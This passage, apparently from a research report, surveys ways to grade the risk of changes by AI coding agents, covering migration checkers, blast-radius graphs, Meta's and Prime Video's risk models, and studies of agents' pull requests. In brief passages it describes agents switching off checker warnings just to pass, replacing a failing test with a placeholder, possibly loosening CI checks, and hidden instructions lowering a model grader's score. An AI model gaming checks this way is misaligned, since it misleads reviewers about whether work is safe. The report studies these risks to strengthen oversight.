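At first, the analysis couldn't run on 80% of the workspaces (separately managed sets of resources) because files with variable values were missing. Automatically finding those files raised the success rate to 85%. For a team that relies on plans, the cautious choice is to grade a change as high risk if its plan fails.

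### Migration checkers

A migration checker compares each statement in a migration with a list of risky operations. Squawk, a checker for PostgreSQL databases, parses the SQL into a syntax tree (a structured outline of the code) and prints a warning beside each problem. For example, an ordinary command to create an index blocks updates to the table while it runs, so Squawk suggests adding the word `concurrently` to avoid this.

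Blocking can stop a service altogether. *Online Schema Evolution is (Almost) Free for Snapshot Databases* (2022) reports a test in which adding a column with the table locked cut throughput to practically zero for five seconds. If the same thing happened to a busy shop's orders table, nobody could check out during that time, and a larger table would presumably stay locked for longer.

Strong Migrations, a checker for Ruby on Rails web applications, stops a risky migration until the developer rewrites it or marks it as safe. It classes an operation as dangerous if it blocks reads or writes for more than a few seconds or has a good chance of causing application errors. Neither criterion covers data loss. Removing a column counts as dangerous because Rails caches the list of columns, so a running application can fail until it restarts. The recommended fix is to deploy code that ignores the column,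 then remove the column in a step marked `safety_assured`. If the shop's agent had done this, the website would have kept working, but the fax numbers would still have been deleted.

So the checker would have stopped the fax migration, but for a reason unrelated to the eventual harm. To learn that the line destroys 41,000 numbers, the shop would need its own check that takes the column's name from the syntax tree and runs one query on the live database to count the rows with a value in that column.

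Table size also matters for blocking. Strong Migrations notes that operations unsafe at scale can be safe on small tables with little traffic. A checker that reads only the file will therefore raise false alarms at a small company.

Checkers also miss some risks. Strong Migrations can't inspect SQL that a developer writes directly, so it blocks all such SQL by default. It doesn't detect dangerous backfills (filling in values for existing rows), and by default it skips its checks when someone reverses a migration. *SQLCheck* (2020), which looks for poor database design, found that checking one statement at a time has low precision and recall because this ignores how the application's other queries use the data. Even a check of the whole application would have missed the accounting script, which was in another repository.

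Agents can also switch off these warnings in the file they are editing, using a comment above the statement in Squawk or a `safety_assured` block in Strong Migrations. An agent may add one just to get its migration to pass, so the grading program could give a high risk grade to any change that adds one. Strong Migrations always requires the block for removing a column, so this rule would hold back every column removal in Rails projects that use it, which seems appropriate.

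Neither project's documentation gives a capture rate or a false-alarm rate. The case for these tools is that their rules follow from how databases lock tables, which doesn't depend on who wrote the migration.

### Comparing dependencies

For dependencies, a program compares the lockfile before and after the change. The program lists every package the change adds, removes or moves to another version, looks each one up in a database of known vulnerabilities, and checks whether the package runs commands during installation. For the shop's one-digit update of the image library, the program might list three extra packages, one of which runs an installation script on every developer's machine.

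This comparison would help against the mistakes that Singla and colleagues counted, because those vulnerabilities were publicly known. It would help much less against a new malicious release, which won't be in any database on its first day. An installation script is only a weak sign of trouble, since many legitimate packages have one. A known vulnerability may also be in a function that the shop never calls. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many harmful dependency changes the comparison would catch.

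The result also goes out of date. *Assay* suggests, as future work, tying a claim of "no known vulnerabilities" to a hash of the lockfile (a short code that changes whenever the file does). Editing the lockfile would then void the claim, but a newly published vulnerability in a package the shop already uses would not, so the claim would also need an expiry date.

### Edits that leave behaviour alone

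Many false alarms come from edits to application code that don't affect how it runs. A program can find some of these edits by parsing the old and new versions into syntax trees, leaving out comments and spacing. If the trees are identical, the application almost certainly behaves as before, so correcting a typo in a comment in the login code no longer requires a review by the security team.

Recognising larger edits is harder. If an agent renames a variable inside one function, the trees differ only in that name, and a program can allow for it. Renaming a function that other files call changes the tree in much the same way but breaks the callers. It follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem that no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so a checker has to leave some harmless edits unrecognised.

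*Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) reports that a catalogue of simple edit types covered an average of 67.1% of changes to conditional statements across 73 open-source repositories. This figure measures how many edits a program can classify by type, not how many it can correctly identify as harmless. Published figures for the latter are hard to find.

Structural rules can badly over-warn about AI-written refactorings. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had five language-model configurations rewrite 150 Java files without changing their behaviour. The researchers then used a set of rules to detect changes to things that other files might rely on, such as public functions, imported packages and annotations. The rules rated 1,365 of the 1,455 complete results (93.8%) as high risk and only eight as low.

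The same analysis detected a broken caller in 106 results (7.3%). Tests were conclusive for 65, of which 60 passed, and the rules had rated 50 of those 60 as high risk. A gate that holds back 94% of changes is little better than blocking every change. The rules may do better on ordinary edits, because Waseem and colleagues chose files with connections to the rest of the repository, and the high-risk rate fell when they required larger changes in dependencies. Passing tests also don't prove that a refactoring is safe. For grading, though, a broken caller looks like a much more useful signal than a change to something public.

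### How far a change reaches

To find callers, a program builds a dependency graph, a map of which parts of the code use which others. It starts at the edited part and follows the links backwards to everything that uses it, directly or indirectly. This gives an estimate of the blast radius within the code.

Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016), in *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, checked such estimates against actual failures. They planted about 17,000 small faults, one at a time, in 10 Java projects and compared the tests that failed with those the graph had predicted would fail. If a graph predicts 10 failures and 8 tests fail, 6 of which it predicted, its precision is 60% (6 of 10) and its recall is 75% (6 of 8). The study compared four graphs, from a basic one that followed only direct calls to one that also followed inheritance and shared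 data. The richer graphs missed fewer failures, but the most basic had the best balance of precision and recall. Planted faults are cruder than most real mistakes, and a failing test is very different from a production incident.

*Assay* bases its review requirements on such a graph. Its blast radius is the set of changed modules plus every module that depends on them, however indirectly:

BR(Δ) = Δ ∪ {m : m depends, directly or indirectly, on a module in Δ}

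Here Δ is the set of changed modules, and a module is a folder. The level of checking depends on the number of changed modules, their share of the repository, and the highest risk score among them. Each risk score comes from the formula based on recent commits and dependents.

| Level | Required before merging |
|---|---|
| 0 | Passing tests for the changed modules |
| 1 | Passing tests for the whole blast radius |
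| 2 | Also a code-style check, a scan for leaked secrets and a critical review |
| 3 | Also a human's approval |

In FastAPI, a popular Python framework, the main package had 38 commits in 90 days and 171 dependents. Both halves of the risk formula are at their maximum, so the package's score is 1. An edit to it reaches 177 of the 195 modules, or 91%, and gets level 3. Most of the other modules are documentation examples that nothing depends on, and 149 of the 195 get level 0.

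The share of modules at level 3 varies widely between projects. Eight of FastAPI's modules (4%) get level 3, against four of the seven in Gin, a framework for the language Go. Developers may edit the central modules most often, so the share of changes that are gated could be higher than the share of modules. The authors claim only that their thresholds are "explicit, monotone in radius and risk, and cheap". Monotone means that a larger radius or a higher risk never lowers the level. They don't test whether changes at level 3 do more harm than changes at level 0.

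The graph is incomplete too. For most languages, *Assay* finds dependencies by searching the text for import statements, so it misses links that a program creates while running. Its check for deleted tests is simpler and probably more reliable. The tool compares the number of tests that ran with the number in earlier evidence, and blocks the merge if the number fell and no human approved the drop. In one scripted scenario, the check caught an agent that broke the code and replaced the failing test with a placeholder. An agent could still get past it by adding a trivial test for each test it removed, so the authors want to track individual tests.

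*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measures reach by traffic, and it scores repairs to running services, such as a restart, rather than code edits. For every service within three steps of the target, it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the chance that the repair will degrade it, then adds up the results. If a restart has a 90% chance of degrading payments (30% of traffic) and a 60% chance of degrading the checkout (50% of traffic), the score is 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.57. An accounting export that runs once a month has almost no traffic, so it would add almost nothing to the score even if it were certain to fail. The cut-offs between low, medium and high are the 33rd and 66th percentiles of 50 past incidents, so about a third of similar cases would be rated high, however dangerous they were.

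*Blast Radius* (2026) counts the files within a set number of steps, but its warning levels depend on how many lines changed, with thresholds at 50, 200, 500 and 1,000. It prompts the developer to stop and check when more than 500 lines change in one file. Counting lines is a sensible way to keep reviews short, but the one-line fax migration wouldn't reach even the lowest level.

### Access, coverage and intent

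The most informative of these analyses need access to live systems. A Terraform plan requires credentials that can read the company's cloud account, and counting fax numbers requires a login to the customer database. If the shop runs a plan on an agent's branch, files in that branch control the planning and can make Terraform start other programs, so the plan carries some of the same danger as an edited CI workflow. Short-lived, read-only credentials for the infrastructure reduce the damage, though read access can be enough to leak secrets.

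Program analysis also can't judge some changes. A wrong returns period of 140 days can't be detected from a plan or syntax tree, nor can a sentence in CLAUDE.md that will mislead every later agent. A program can report that the alert limit rose from 2% to 50%, but someone has to decide whether 50% is too high. The shop still needs path rules for such files. It can also use path rules to choose the analyser for each file, and let the analysis lower a grade only if it finished and covered every file in the change.

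Even a complete analysis doesn't include the purpose of the change. Suppose a customer's lawyer demands that the shop erase all fax numbers, and the agent writes the same migration. The computed effect is again 41,000 deleted values, but this time the deletion is intended. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to compare the effect with the request, which is in ordinary language.

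## Do language models that read the change predict harm better?

A language model can read an edit together with the request behind it, which effect analysis can't do. In the first large test, at Meta in 2024, the best such model caught about one and a half times as many incidents as a statistical score when each held back 10% of changes. But that model was trained on nearly 2,000 past incidents, and general models that only follow written instructions have done worse.

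### Learning from incidents or following a definition

A team can build such a grader by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on examples of a single task. The examples are past changes, each labeled by whether it caused an incident. The model then estimates the probability that a new change will cause an incident, and the team holds back the changes that score highest.

A team without enough incident records can instead prompt a general model with a written definition of risk. Adams and colleagues describe another Meta model that works this way. It compares the edits in a change with a list of safe signals, such as formatting, extra logging, new tests and the removal of dead code, and a list of risk signals, such as logic errors, security holes and major restructuring. It can accept a change only if every edit fits the safe list and the model's confidence is at least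 8 out of 10.

Anyone can read such a definition and correct it. But the fax migration would fit this safe list well, because the agent's search had found nothing that used the column, and a model could reasonably class the deletion as dead code removal. A fine-tuned model might do better if enough dropped columns had caused incidents.

Abreu and colleagues considered prompting a language model for Meta's risk score but decided against it. They needed to rank changes by risk, and the numbers a model writes out for different changes are not on a common scale. Long changes also left too little room in the prompt for examples. Models can now read far longer prompts, but the lack of a common scale is still a problem.

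### Meta's 2024 experiment

Abreu and colleagues trained their models on 855,282 changes from one organisation within Meta, 1,981 of which had caused incidents. They tested the models on 181,052 later changes, from July to early October 2023, with 305 incidents, a rate of 0.17%. Because harmful changes were rare, they resampled the training data, but not the test data, to five harmless changes for each harmful one.

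The baseline was the logistic regression Meta was already using, which can't read the edit. It closely resembles Meta's earlier statistical scores but also uses the incident record of each file's folder, which should help with new migration files.

The study compared three language models with the regression. StarBERT belongs to the RoBERTa family, an older type of model that is better suited to classifying text than writing it. iCodeLlama-34B is a general code model with 34 billion parameters that Meta trained further on its own code. iDiffLlama-13B is less than half that size, but Meta trained it on past code changes as well as finished files.

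Abreu and colleagues call their fine-tuning method for the two larger models "risk alignment". It has four steps:

1. Take a past change's title, test plan, file names and edited lines, and put them between markers that identify the task.
2. Add a 1 at the end if the change caused an incident, or a 0 if it didn't.
3. Train the model to produce that last digit.
4. For a new change, leave the digit out and read off the probability that the model assigns to 1.

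Harmful changes made up a sixth of the training data but are far rarer in practice, so a predicted probability of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of an incident. Only the order of the scores matters for gating.

The researchers also tried both large models without alignment. They trained a small separate classifier on each model's internal numerical summary of a change. The table shows the share of incidents each method captured.

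| Method | 5% gated | 10% gated | 50% gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, not aligned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, aligned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, not aligned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, aligned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Of the 305 incidents, the best model captured 80 at the lowest gating rate, compared with 57 for the regression (1.40 times as many). It captured 129 compared with 85 at the middle rate (1.52 times) and 270 compared with 258 at the highest (1.05 times). The 12 extra incidents at the highest rate could be due to chance, but the 44 at the middle rate almost certainly aren't. The gain is therefore clearest when a team can check only a small share of its changes.

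Models that read the code did not always predict harm better. Without alignment, both large models captured fewer incidents than a regression that doesn't read the code. StarBERT, which was trained on labelled changes, also did worse than the regression at every rate. Training on past changes seems to have mattered more than size, since the 13-billion-parameter model did better than the larger one.

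Even the best model raises many false alarms. At the 10% rate, Meta would hold back about 18,100 changes to catch 129 incidents. That is 140 changes for each incident caught, compared with 213 for the regression. Kapel and colleagues, who studied changes at the bank ING, consider low precision unavoidable when incidents are this rare. They recommend using such scores to sort changes into a few risk levels, so that experts review the highest-ranked changes and nobody treats a high score as proof that a change is harmful.

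### Reading the edit or recognising the file

The aligned models received file names along with the code, so they may partly have learned which of Meta's paths are dangerous. Abreu and colleagues didn't test them without the names, but they tested the best model, without further training, on a second organisation whose changes touched a separate part of the code. Of 160 incidents there, it captured 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% at the three gating rates, against 11.9%, 26.3% and 84.4% for that organisation's own regression. Memorised paths can't explain these results, although general clues such as the word "migrations" in a folder name could still have helped.

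Abreu and colleagues also don't give an end date for the past changes they trained the model on. If those changes run into the test months, the model may have learned from some of the later repairs.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReDef*, tested more directly whether fine-tuned models use the meaning of an edit. They collected 13,432 edits to single functions in C and C++ projects, 3,164 of them faulty edits that developers had later reverted. After fine-tuning several smaller models, they swapped the added and deleted code. In the shop, such a swap would turn the login edit that opened every order to every customer into its own repair. A model that understood edits should do much worse on swapped code, but the F1 score of the best model only went from 0.397 to 0.395. F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged edits that are faulty) and recall R:

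F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The models' scores had little room to fall, because flagging every edit in that dataset would already give an F1 of about 0.38. The result is a reason to doubt small models on hard examples, but it gives little reason to doubt a model that clearly beats its baseline, as Meta's did.

Meta's experiment also left out the experts' path lists, so it doesn't directly compare a language model with path rules. But the regression beat those lists in the earlier study, and the language model beat a similar regression in this one, so the model would probably beat the lists too, at least at predicting incidents.

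### Meta's score since 2024

Abreu and colleagues then combined the two methods by adding the language model's score to the regression as another input. If the model doesn't return a score in time, the regression uses the average score instead.

In 2025, Meta described its risk score as a fine-tuned Llama model with 19 uses, including choosing which tests to run. The company was also building models for configuration changes. During a major partner event in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". Meta gives no incident count or comparison group, so these results show that the score is practical but not how many incidents it prevented. By 2026 the score ran on Llama3-70B, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*. The paper doesn't name the company, but its authors work at Meta.

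None of these later accounts repeats the comparison with the regression. Adams and colleagues mention a 60% capture rate, which would be a big improvement on 42.3%, but it is an example of what Meta wants, not a measurement.

*DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) describes a public version that teams outside Meta can try. It is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 106,674 commits from 14 Apache projects, with older commits used for training and the newest for testing. Its AUC was 0.895, against 0.80 to 0.815 for three earlier models. The labels mark bugs, most of which never became incidents, and Llama's original training data may have included the Apache code.

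The tool's reported capture rates may be unreliable. Sayedsalehi and colleagues report that the 5% of commits rated riskiest contained 31.5% of the buggy ones. But their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that about 19% of the test commits were buggy. If so, the top 5% could contain at most 26% of the buggy commits.

### Prime Video's study

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, a paper from Amazon's streaming service, uses a language model only to measure the change. A conventional classifier then labels the change as risky or not.

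The researchers started from 377 incident reports in which engineers had blamed a change. They took the 40 software packages that appeared most often, which gave them 100 code reviews and 149 harmful commits. For comparison, they added 2,831 commits not linked to an incident, so that 5% of the sample was harmful, the same share as in Prime Video's production code.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 then read each commit and filled in measurements such as the length of the code, the depth of nesting and the number of lines added. The team had first written separate scripts for Java, Kotlin and TypeScript, but these kept breaking. In a check of 60 samples, the model's values correlated with the scripts' values at 0.73, so they were only roughly accurate. Ordinary style checkers counted violations of coding rules. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, used all 28 measurements.

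The study's main results are a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81, averaged over this dataset and a sample of the Apache data. On Prime Video's commits, recall was 0.788 and precision was 0.926, so the classifier flagged about 127 of the 2,980 commits and caught 117 of the 149 harmful ones. As a gate, it would have held back 4.3% of changes and caught 79% of the harmful ones. Meta's best model caught 26% while holding back a similar share of changes.

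Prime Video's results do not show that its method is three times as good as Meta's, because the two companies tested differently. Prime Video divided its commits at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, so its classifier could be trained on commits made after the ones it was tested on. The 149 harmful commits also came from only 100 reviews, so commits from the same review could appear in both the training and test data. Meta tested only on changes made after those it trained on. Prime Video's paper leaves a test by date to future work, although its discussion attributes the same figures to "held-out 2024 production data".

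The choice of commits may also have raised the classifier's score. The harmful ones came from 40 packages with many incidents, and the paper doesn't say whether the harmless ones came from the same packages. If they didn't, the classifier could have scored well by recognising the package.

Harmful changes were also 30 times as common in this sample as in Meta's. If the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 93% to about 29% at Meta's incident rate.

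In the study, measurements of the code's structure gave an F1 of 0.809 on their own, compared with 0.565 for measurements of how much had changed. Leaving out the amount of change made almost no difference to the F1 (0.848 against 0.846).

However, the structural group includes the number of classes and the length of the code as well as complexity. At Meta, length was almost interchangeable with complexity. Such measurements can also identify individual files. With a random split, the classifier might recognise a file that had already caused an incident, in which case it would in effect be scoring the file's history.

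The researchers also prompted Claude to judge the risk directly, giving it the change, the measurements and some business context. With six labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 0.779 and a precision of 0.157, for an F1 of 0.261. It flagged about 25% of commits and caught 78% of the harmful ones, about three times as many as flagging the same number at random would catch. XGBoost looks far better, but any leak between training and test data would have helped only XGBoost. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an F1 of 0.216 with the same kind of prompt. Both Claude models date from 2025.

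### Pointing to the risky lines

When a regression holds back a change, engineers can at least see which facts raised the risk score, but a language model gives them only the score. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* tries to explain the language model's score by highlighting part of the change.

The method uses attention, the weights inside the model that control how strongly each piece of the input affects the next output. When the model produces its 0 or 1, the software records the attention on every piece of the change and combines the values into a score for each line, each hunk (a continuous block of edits) and each file. It sets the scores of test files to zero. The highlighting takes almost no extra computation because the model computes attention anyway. The researchers chose not to ask the model for a written explanation because it might invent one.

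To check the highlights, engineers marked the lines that had caused real outages. The two top-scoring hunks included at least one of those lines in 53.85% of cases and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. Highlighting only the top hunk lowered the figures to 30.76% and 15.37%. The study doesn't give the number of outages, but nearly all its percentages are multiples of 1/26, so there may have been only 26. It also doesn't compare the method with a simple rule such as highlighting the two longest hunks.

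Of 55 responses from engineers who tried the highlighting tool, 48 were negative. Some engineers complained that it highlighted boilerplate, tests or generated code. High attention also doesn't show whether a line raised or lowered the score. Highlighting can't help with a one-line change like the fax migration.

### Grades that move with the prompt

A risk estimate should depend on the change, not on what the team plans to do with the estimate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for four commercial models, using 720 patches written by a coding agent. Half of the patches passed their tests. Each model had to estimate the probability that a patch would fail and then accept or reject it.

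The right cut-off for rejecting a patch depends on costs:

cut-off = cost of rejecting a good patch ÷ (cost of accepting a bad patch + cost of rejecting a good patch)

If accepting a bad patch is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the cut-off is a 50% risk of failure. If it is ten times as harmful, the cut-off falls to 1/11, or about 9%. A patch with a 20% risk should then be rejected instead of accepted, but its estimated risk should still be 20%.

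In the experiment, the models' probability estimates shifted by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average when only the costs and the cut-off in the prompt changed. Much of this seems to be ordinary variation between calls, because repeating the same prompt also changed the estimates. The remaining shift was 2 to 7 points, and for one of the four models it could have been chance. In a controlled part of the experiment, three of the models gave lower risk estimates on average when bad patches cost more. All four then made decisions that were worse than rejecting every patch.

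Kudum and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model only for the risk, calibrate its answers against known outcomes, and apply the costs in ordinary code. With equal costs, this did better than rejecting every patch. With costs of ten to one, it rejected every patch, because the estimates were too weak to identify any as safe enough. The best model's mean squared error was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% on this balanced set. The models couldn't run code, which probably held them back, and the study measured failed tests rather than incidents.

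Calibration is also a common answer to overconfidence. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models and found that adjusting confidence for individual edits and groups of similar cases worked better than applying one correction to everything. The study measured models' confidence in their own repairs, so it is better evidence for the technique than for any particular risk grade. Calibration also needs data on past outcomes, and a team may have chosen prompting so that it wouldn't need that data. A single correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve a ranking, so the same changes would still be in the top 10%.

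Asking a prompted grader for more reasoning can make it worse. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models rejected more of the correct solutions when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen suggest treating the proposed fix as evidence by running tests on both the original code and the fixed version, but this works only for code with good tests.

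### Text that misleads the grader

Meta's model reads a title and test plan that the change's author wrote, so a reassuring description or an instruction hidden in the code could lower the grade. Neither can lower a grade set by a path rule. Meta's and Prime Video's experiments didn't include changes written to mislead the model.

*SENTRY* (2026) describes a system for grading IT changes at financial institutions, meant to replace questionnaires that requesters fill in about their own changes. The paper argues that the questionnaires reward people who know how to make a change look less risky, and that many major incidents began with changes graded as low risk.

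A team could hide titles and descriptions, but the model would still see code comments and could no longer compare the edit with its stated purpose. Prime Video's design limits the effect of misleading text because a reassuring comment has little influence on a count of nested loops, although the model also used the commit message to classify the type of change. For the most dangerous classes of file, the safest approach is to let the model raise the grade set by the path rule but never lower it.

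### Shared blind spots

If similar models write and grade a change, the grader may overlook whatever the writer overlooked. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied the writing side of this problem in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collecting 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second repaired a defect the first had introduced. In one pair, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it detects virtual environments, which are isolated sets of Python packages. The change passed review, and 23 days later users reported that Pytest didn't recognise environments from the package manager conda.

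Eleven models then attempted the first task in each pair without any hint of the later defect. On average they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but also avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect, the success rate rose to 91.2%. Prompts to think ahead helped some models (Claude Opus 5 gained 11 percentage points), but often made them worse at the original task. Popular add-on instructions for code review didn't help.

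Patel and colleagues chose only defects that the original developers and reviewers had missed, so their result doesn't show that agents have worse foresight than people. It also doesn't show that a model grading someone else's change would miss the same defects.

Using a different company's model as the grader isn't enough to predict harm well. In Kudum and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model wrote the patches and models from four other companies judged them, but the results were weak, as described above. Adding a fifth company's model as a second opinion barely improved on the best of the four.

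The jump to 91.2% suggests that a grader may do better with a specific question for each class of file, since the models could usually deal with a defect once they knew what to look for. For a dropped column, the question could be which programs outside the repository read it. Nobody has yet shown that such questions improve risk grades.

### Computing costs and incident records

Abreu and colleagues used 64 high-end graphics processors for two to four hours to align a model, while the regression trains on ordinary processors in minutes. The regression takes more of the engineers' time because they must choose and prepare its facts by hand. Smaller teams can train a language model on less hardware. Sayedsalehi and colleagues trained theirs in about two weeks on a single processor with 20 GB of memory, and it takes up to five seconds to score a change.

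At five seconds each, scoring the shop's 1,000 weekly changes would take less than an hour and a half of computing. If the shop holds back 100 of them and each takes a reviewer ten minutes, reviewers spend almost 17 hours on them, so the score's accuracy matters more than its computing time. Records of past incidents are again the scarcest resource, and companies with few incidents have to use a prompted model or one trained on other people's bugs.

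### What the change doesn't contain

A model that reads only the change would have missed the accounting script, however well it interpreted SQL. Prime Video's researchers want to add a map of service dependencies. *SENTRY* addresses the same problem, since the person requesting a change may not know about dependent applications, recent incidents or similar changes that failed. It combines a classifier that uses 27 structured facts with a language model that uses the text of change requests.

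Facts about the people responsible for a change can also help predict harm. At ING, Kapel and colleagues found that the total length of a team's past outages significantly affected the risk of its next change. Reading the code would not reveal this history. Using it depends on good records, though, and at ING the field that linked changes to IT products was often empty.

A model can also receive the results of effect analysis, such as the finding that the migration would delete 41,000 fax numbers. The most useful information for the shop would have been a log of every program that had read the column, covering more than a month because the accounting export ran only at month-end.

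## What happens when agents edit high-consequence files?

Most research on agents' changes uses public pull requests on GitHub, where anyone can see whether maintainers merged a change, how long they took and whether the build passed. By these measures, agents' edits to pipelines, infrastructure and security code look fairly ordinary. Maintainers merge most of them, and the differences between agents are often larger than the difference between agents and people. Nobody seems to have traced these edits to production incidents, as Meta did for changes to its own codebase, or to have studied agents' database migrations.

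Across all files, agents' changes do slightly worse than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) covers 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of human pull requests. Most rejections were for project reasons, such as a preference for another solution or the size of the change, rather than flaws in the code.

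### One dataset and one busy agent

Seven of the main studies draw on the same 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work. The pull requests cover 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity on GitHub). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) dates them from December 2024 to July 2025. The studies group them by product, not by model, so they describe what five products did on the models of that time, and all five have since moved to newer ones. Agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they count the same pull requests.

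OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 65%. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that maintainers merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests but 43.0% of GitHub Copilot's. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that a single repository supplied 8,913 pull requests, more than a quarter of the total.

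Averages over all agents therefore mostly describe Codex. If Codex rarely edits a certain kind of file, the merge rate for those files will look low even if no agent does worse on them than on others.

Rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. Ehsani and colleagues sorted a sample of 600 rejected pull requests by the main reason for rejection. That reason was a lack of meaningful human engagement in 228 cases, duplication of other work in 142, failed builds or tests in 99, and an incorrect or incomplete implementation in only 34.

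### CI configuration

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) compares 2,383 AIDev pull requests that edit CI files with 31,197 that don't. It has no human comparison group. About 7% of the pull requests edit CI files, but these files make up only about 1.1% of all the files that agents changed. The 3.25% in the paper's abstract is the share for all YAML files, which include many other kinds of configuration. Nearly all the CI edits were to GitHub Actions files.

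Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests with CI edits and 71.80% of the others. This looks like slightly stricter treatment of CI, but the figures for each agent tell a different story:

| Agent | Merged, with CI edits | Merged, without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% | −5.9 |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% | +10.9 |
| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% | +2.1 |
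| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% | −5.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% | +17.8 |
| All agents | 67.8% | 71.8% | −4.0 |

If we weight each agent's difference by its share of the whole dataset, the average is close to zero. The 4-point gap seems to arise mainly because agents with low merge rates produce more of the CI edits, so it is not good evidence that reviewers are harder on CI files.

Ehsani and colleagues found the opposite when they grouped pull requests by AIDev's label for their main task. Those labelled as CI work merged 79% of the time, against 71.5% overall. Only about 400 pull requests have that label, so most pull requests that edit a CI file are mainly about something else. Perhaps maintainers are more willing to merge a CI change they asked for than one they find inside a new feature.

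Ghaleb also looked at 99,930 runs of GitHub's build service. Runs succeeded 75.59% of the time for pull requests that edited the service's workflow files and 74.87% for other pull requests, a difference that could be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code.

Editing a workflow can change what counts as success, so that conclusion is too strong. The build counts as a success whether an agent repairs the payment code or drops the shop's failing payment test from the workflow. For three agents, builds succeeded significantly more often when the pull request edited a workflow. Ghaleb suggests that the agents took more care, tested more before submitting or chose simpler changes. They may also have removed or loosened failing checks, and the success rates don't show how often that happened.

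A passing build shows that the new workflow file is valid and that the remaining steps finished. It usually can't show that deployment still works, because many teams run the deployment steps only after the merge. A more informative test would run the main branch's old workflow on the agent's new code, then list the steps and tests that appear in only one of the two versions. Any researcher with the same pull requests could try this, though many old builds would no longer run.

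### Application and deployment files together

When an agent adds a feature and edits the deployment files in the same pull request, a reviewer has to understand both changes. Soualhi and Suleiman measured how often people review such mixed changes. Their file classes group lockfiles with documentation. They used pull requests opened in June and July 2025 and merged by the end of August. One sample has 21,855 agent pull requests from a later version of AIDev. The other, from a collection called MOSAIC-3M, has 2,570 from agents and 2,574 from people.

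Mixed changes made up 4.48% of the agents' merged pull requests in the first sample and 4.55% in the second, compared with 3.30% of the humans'. About three quarters of the agents' mixed changes touched CI files.

The researchers then paired each mixed change with an application-only change by the same agent that involved a similar number of application files, the same group of languages and the same part of the repository. The table shows how many of these changes merged with no comment or review on GitHub from anyone but the author.

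| Group | Pairs | Application files only | Application and deployment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Humans, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Adding deployment files had no consistent effect on how often agents' changes merged without review. Such merges became slightly rarer in the large sample and more common in the small one, though that increase could be due to chance. The difference between agents and humans was much larger. In MOSAIC-3M, 45 of the 80 mixed agent changes merged without outside review, compared with 15 of the 79 mixed human changes.

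Project owners who use agents and merge their own work don't account for the whole gap. Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 pull requests from contributors without merge rights, and found that other people reviewed 82.7% of the human-written pull requests and 63.6% of the agent-written ones. However, code without an outside review may still have been read. A developer who directs an agent may read all of its code before opening the pull request, and GitHub has no record of that.

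Changes that mixed deployment files with application code took longer to merge in the AIDev pairs, but the typical delay was much smaller than the 13 hours the paper reports. That figure is the difference between the median waits, which were 3.5 hours for application-only changes and 16.6 hours for mixed ones. In half of the pairs, the mixed change took at most 50 minutes longer than its partner. MOSAIC-3M showed no clear delay. In AIDev, changes with CI files or cloud definitions had the longest waits, while container definitions made no detectable difference.

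If the shop's repository worked like these, its path rules might not be getting the right people to look. The median time to merge for mixed agent changes that merged without review was about half an hour, which doesn't give a specialist long to notice them.

### Infrastructure

The largest and most recent study, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (October 2026), covers 349,975 infrastructure-as-code pull requests from 49,241 repositories, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents opened fewer than 100 of these a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, so much of their work in this sample is newer than the 33,596 AIDev pull requests, which end in July 2025.

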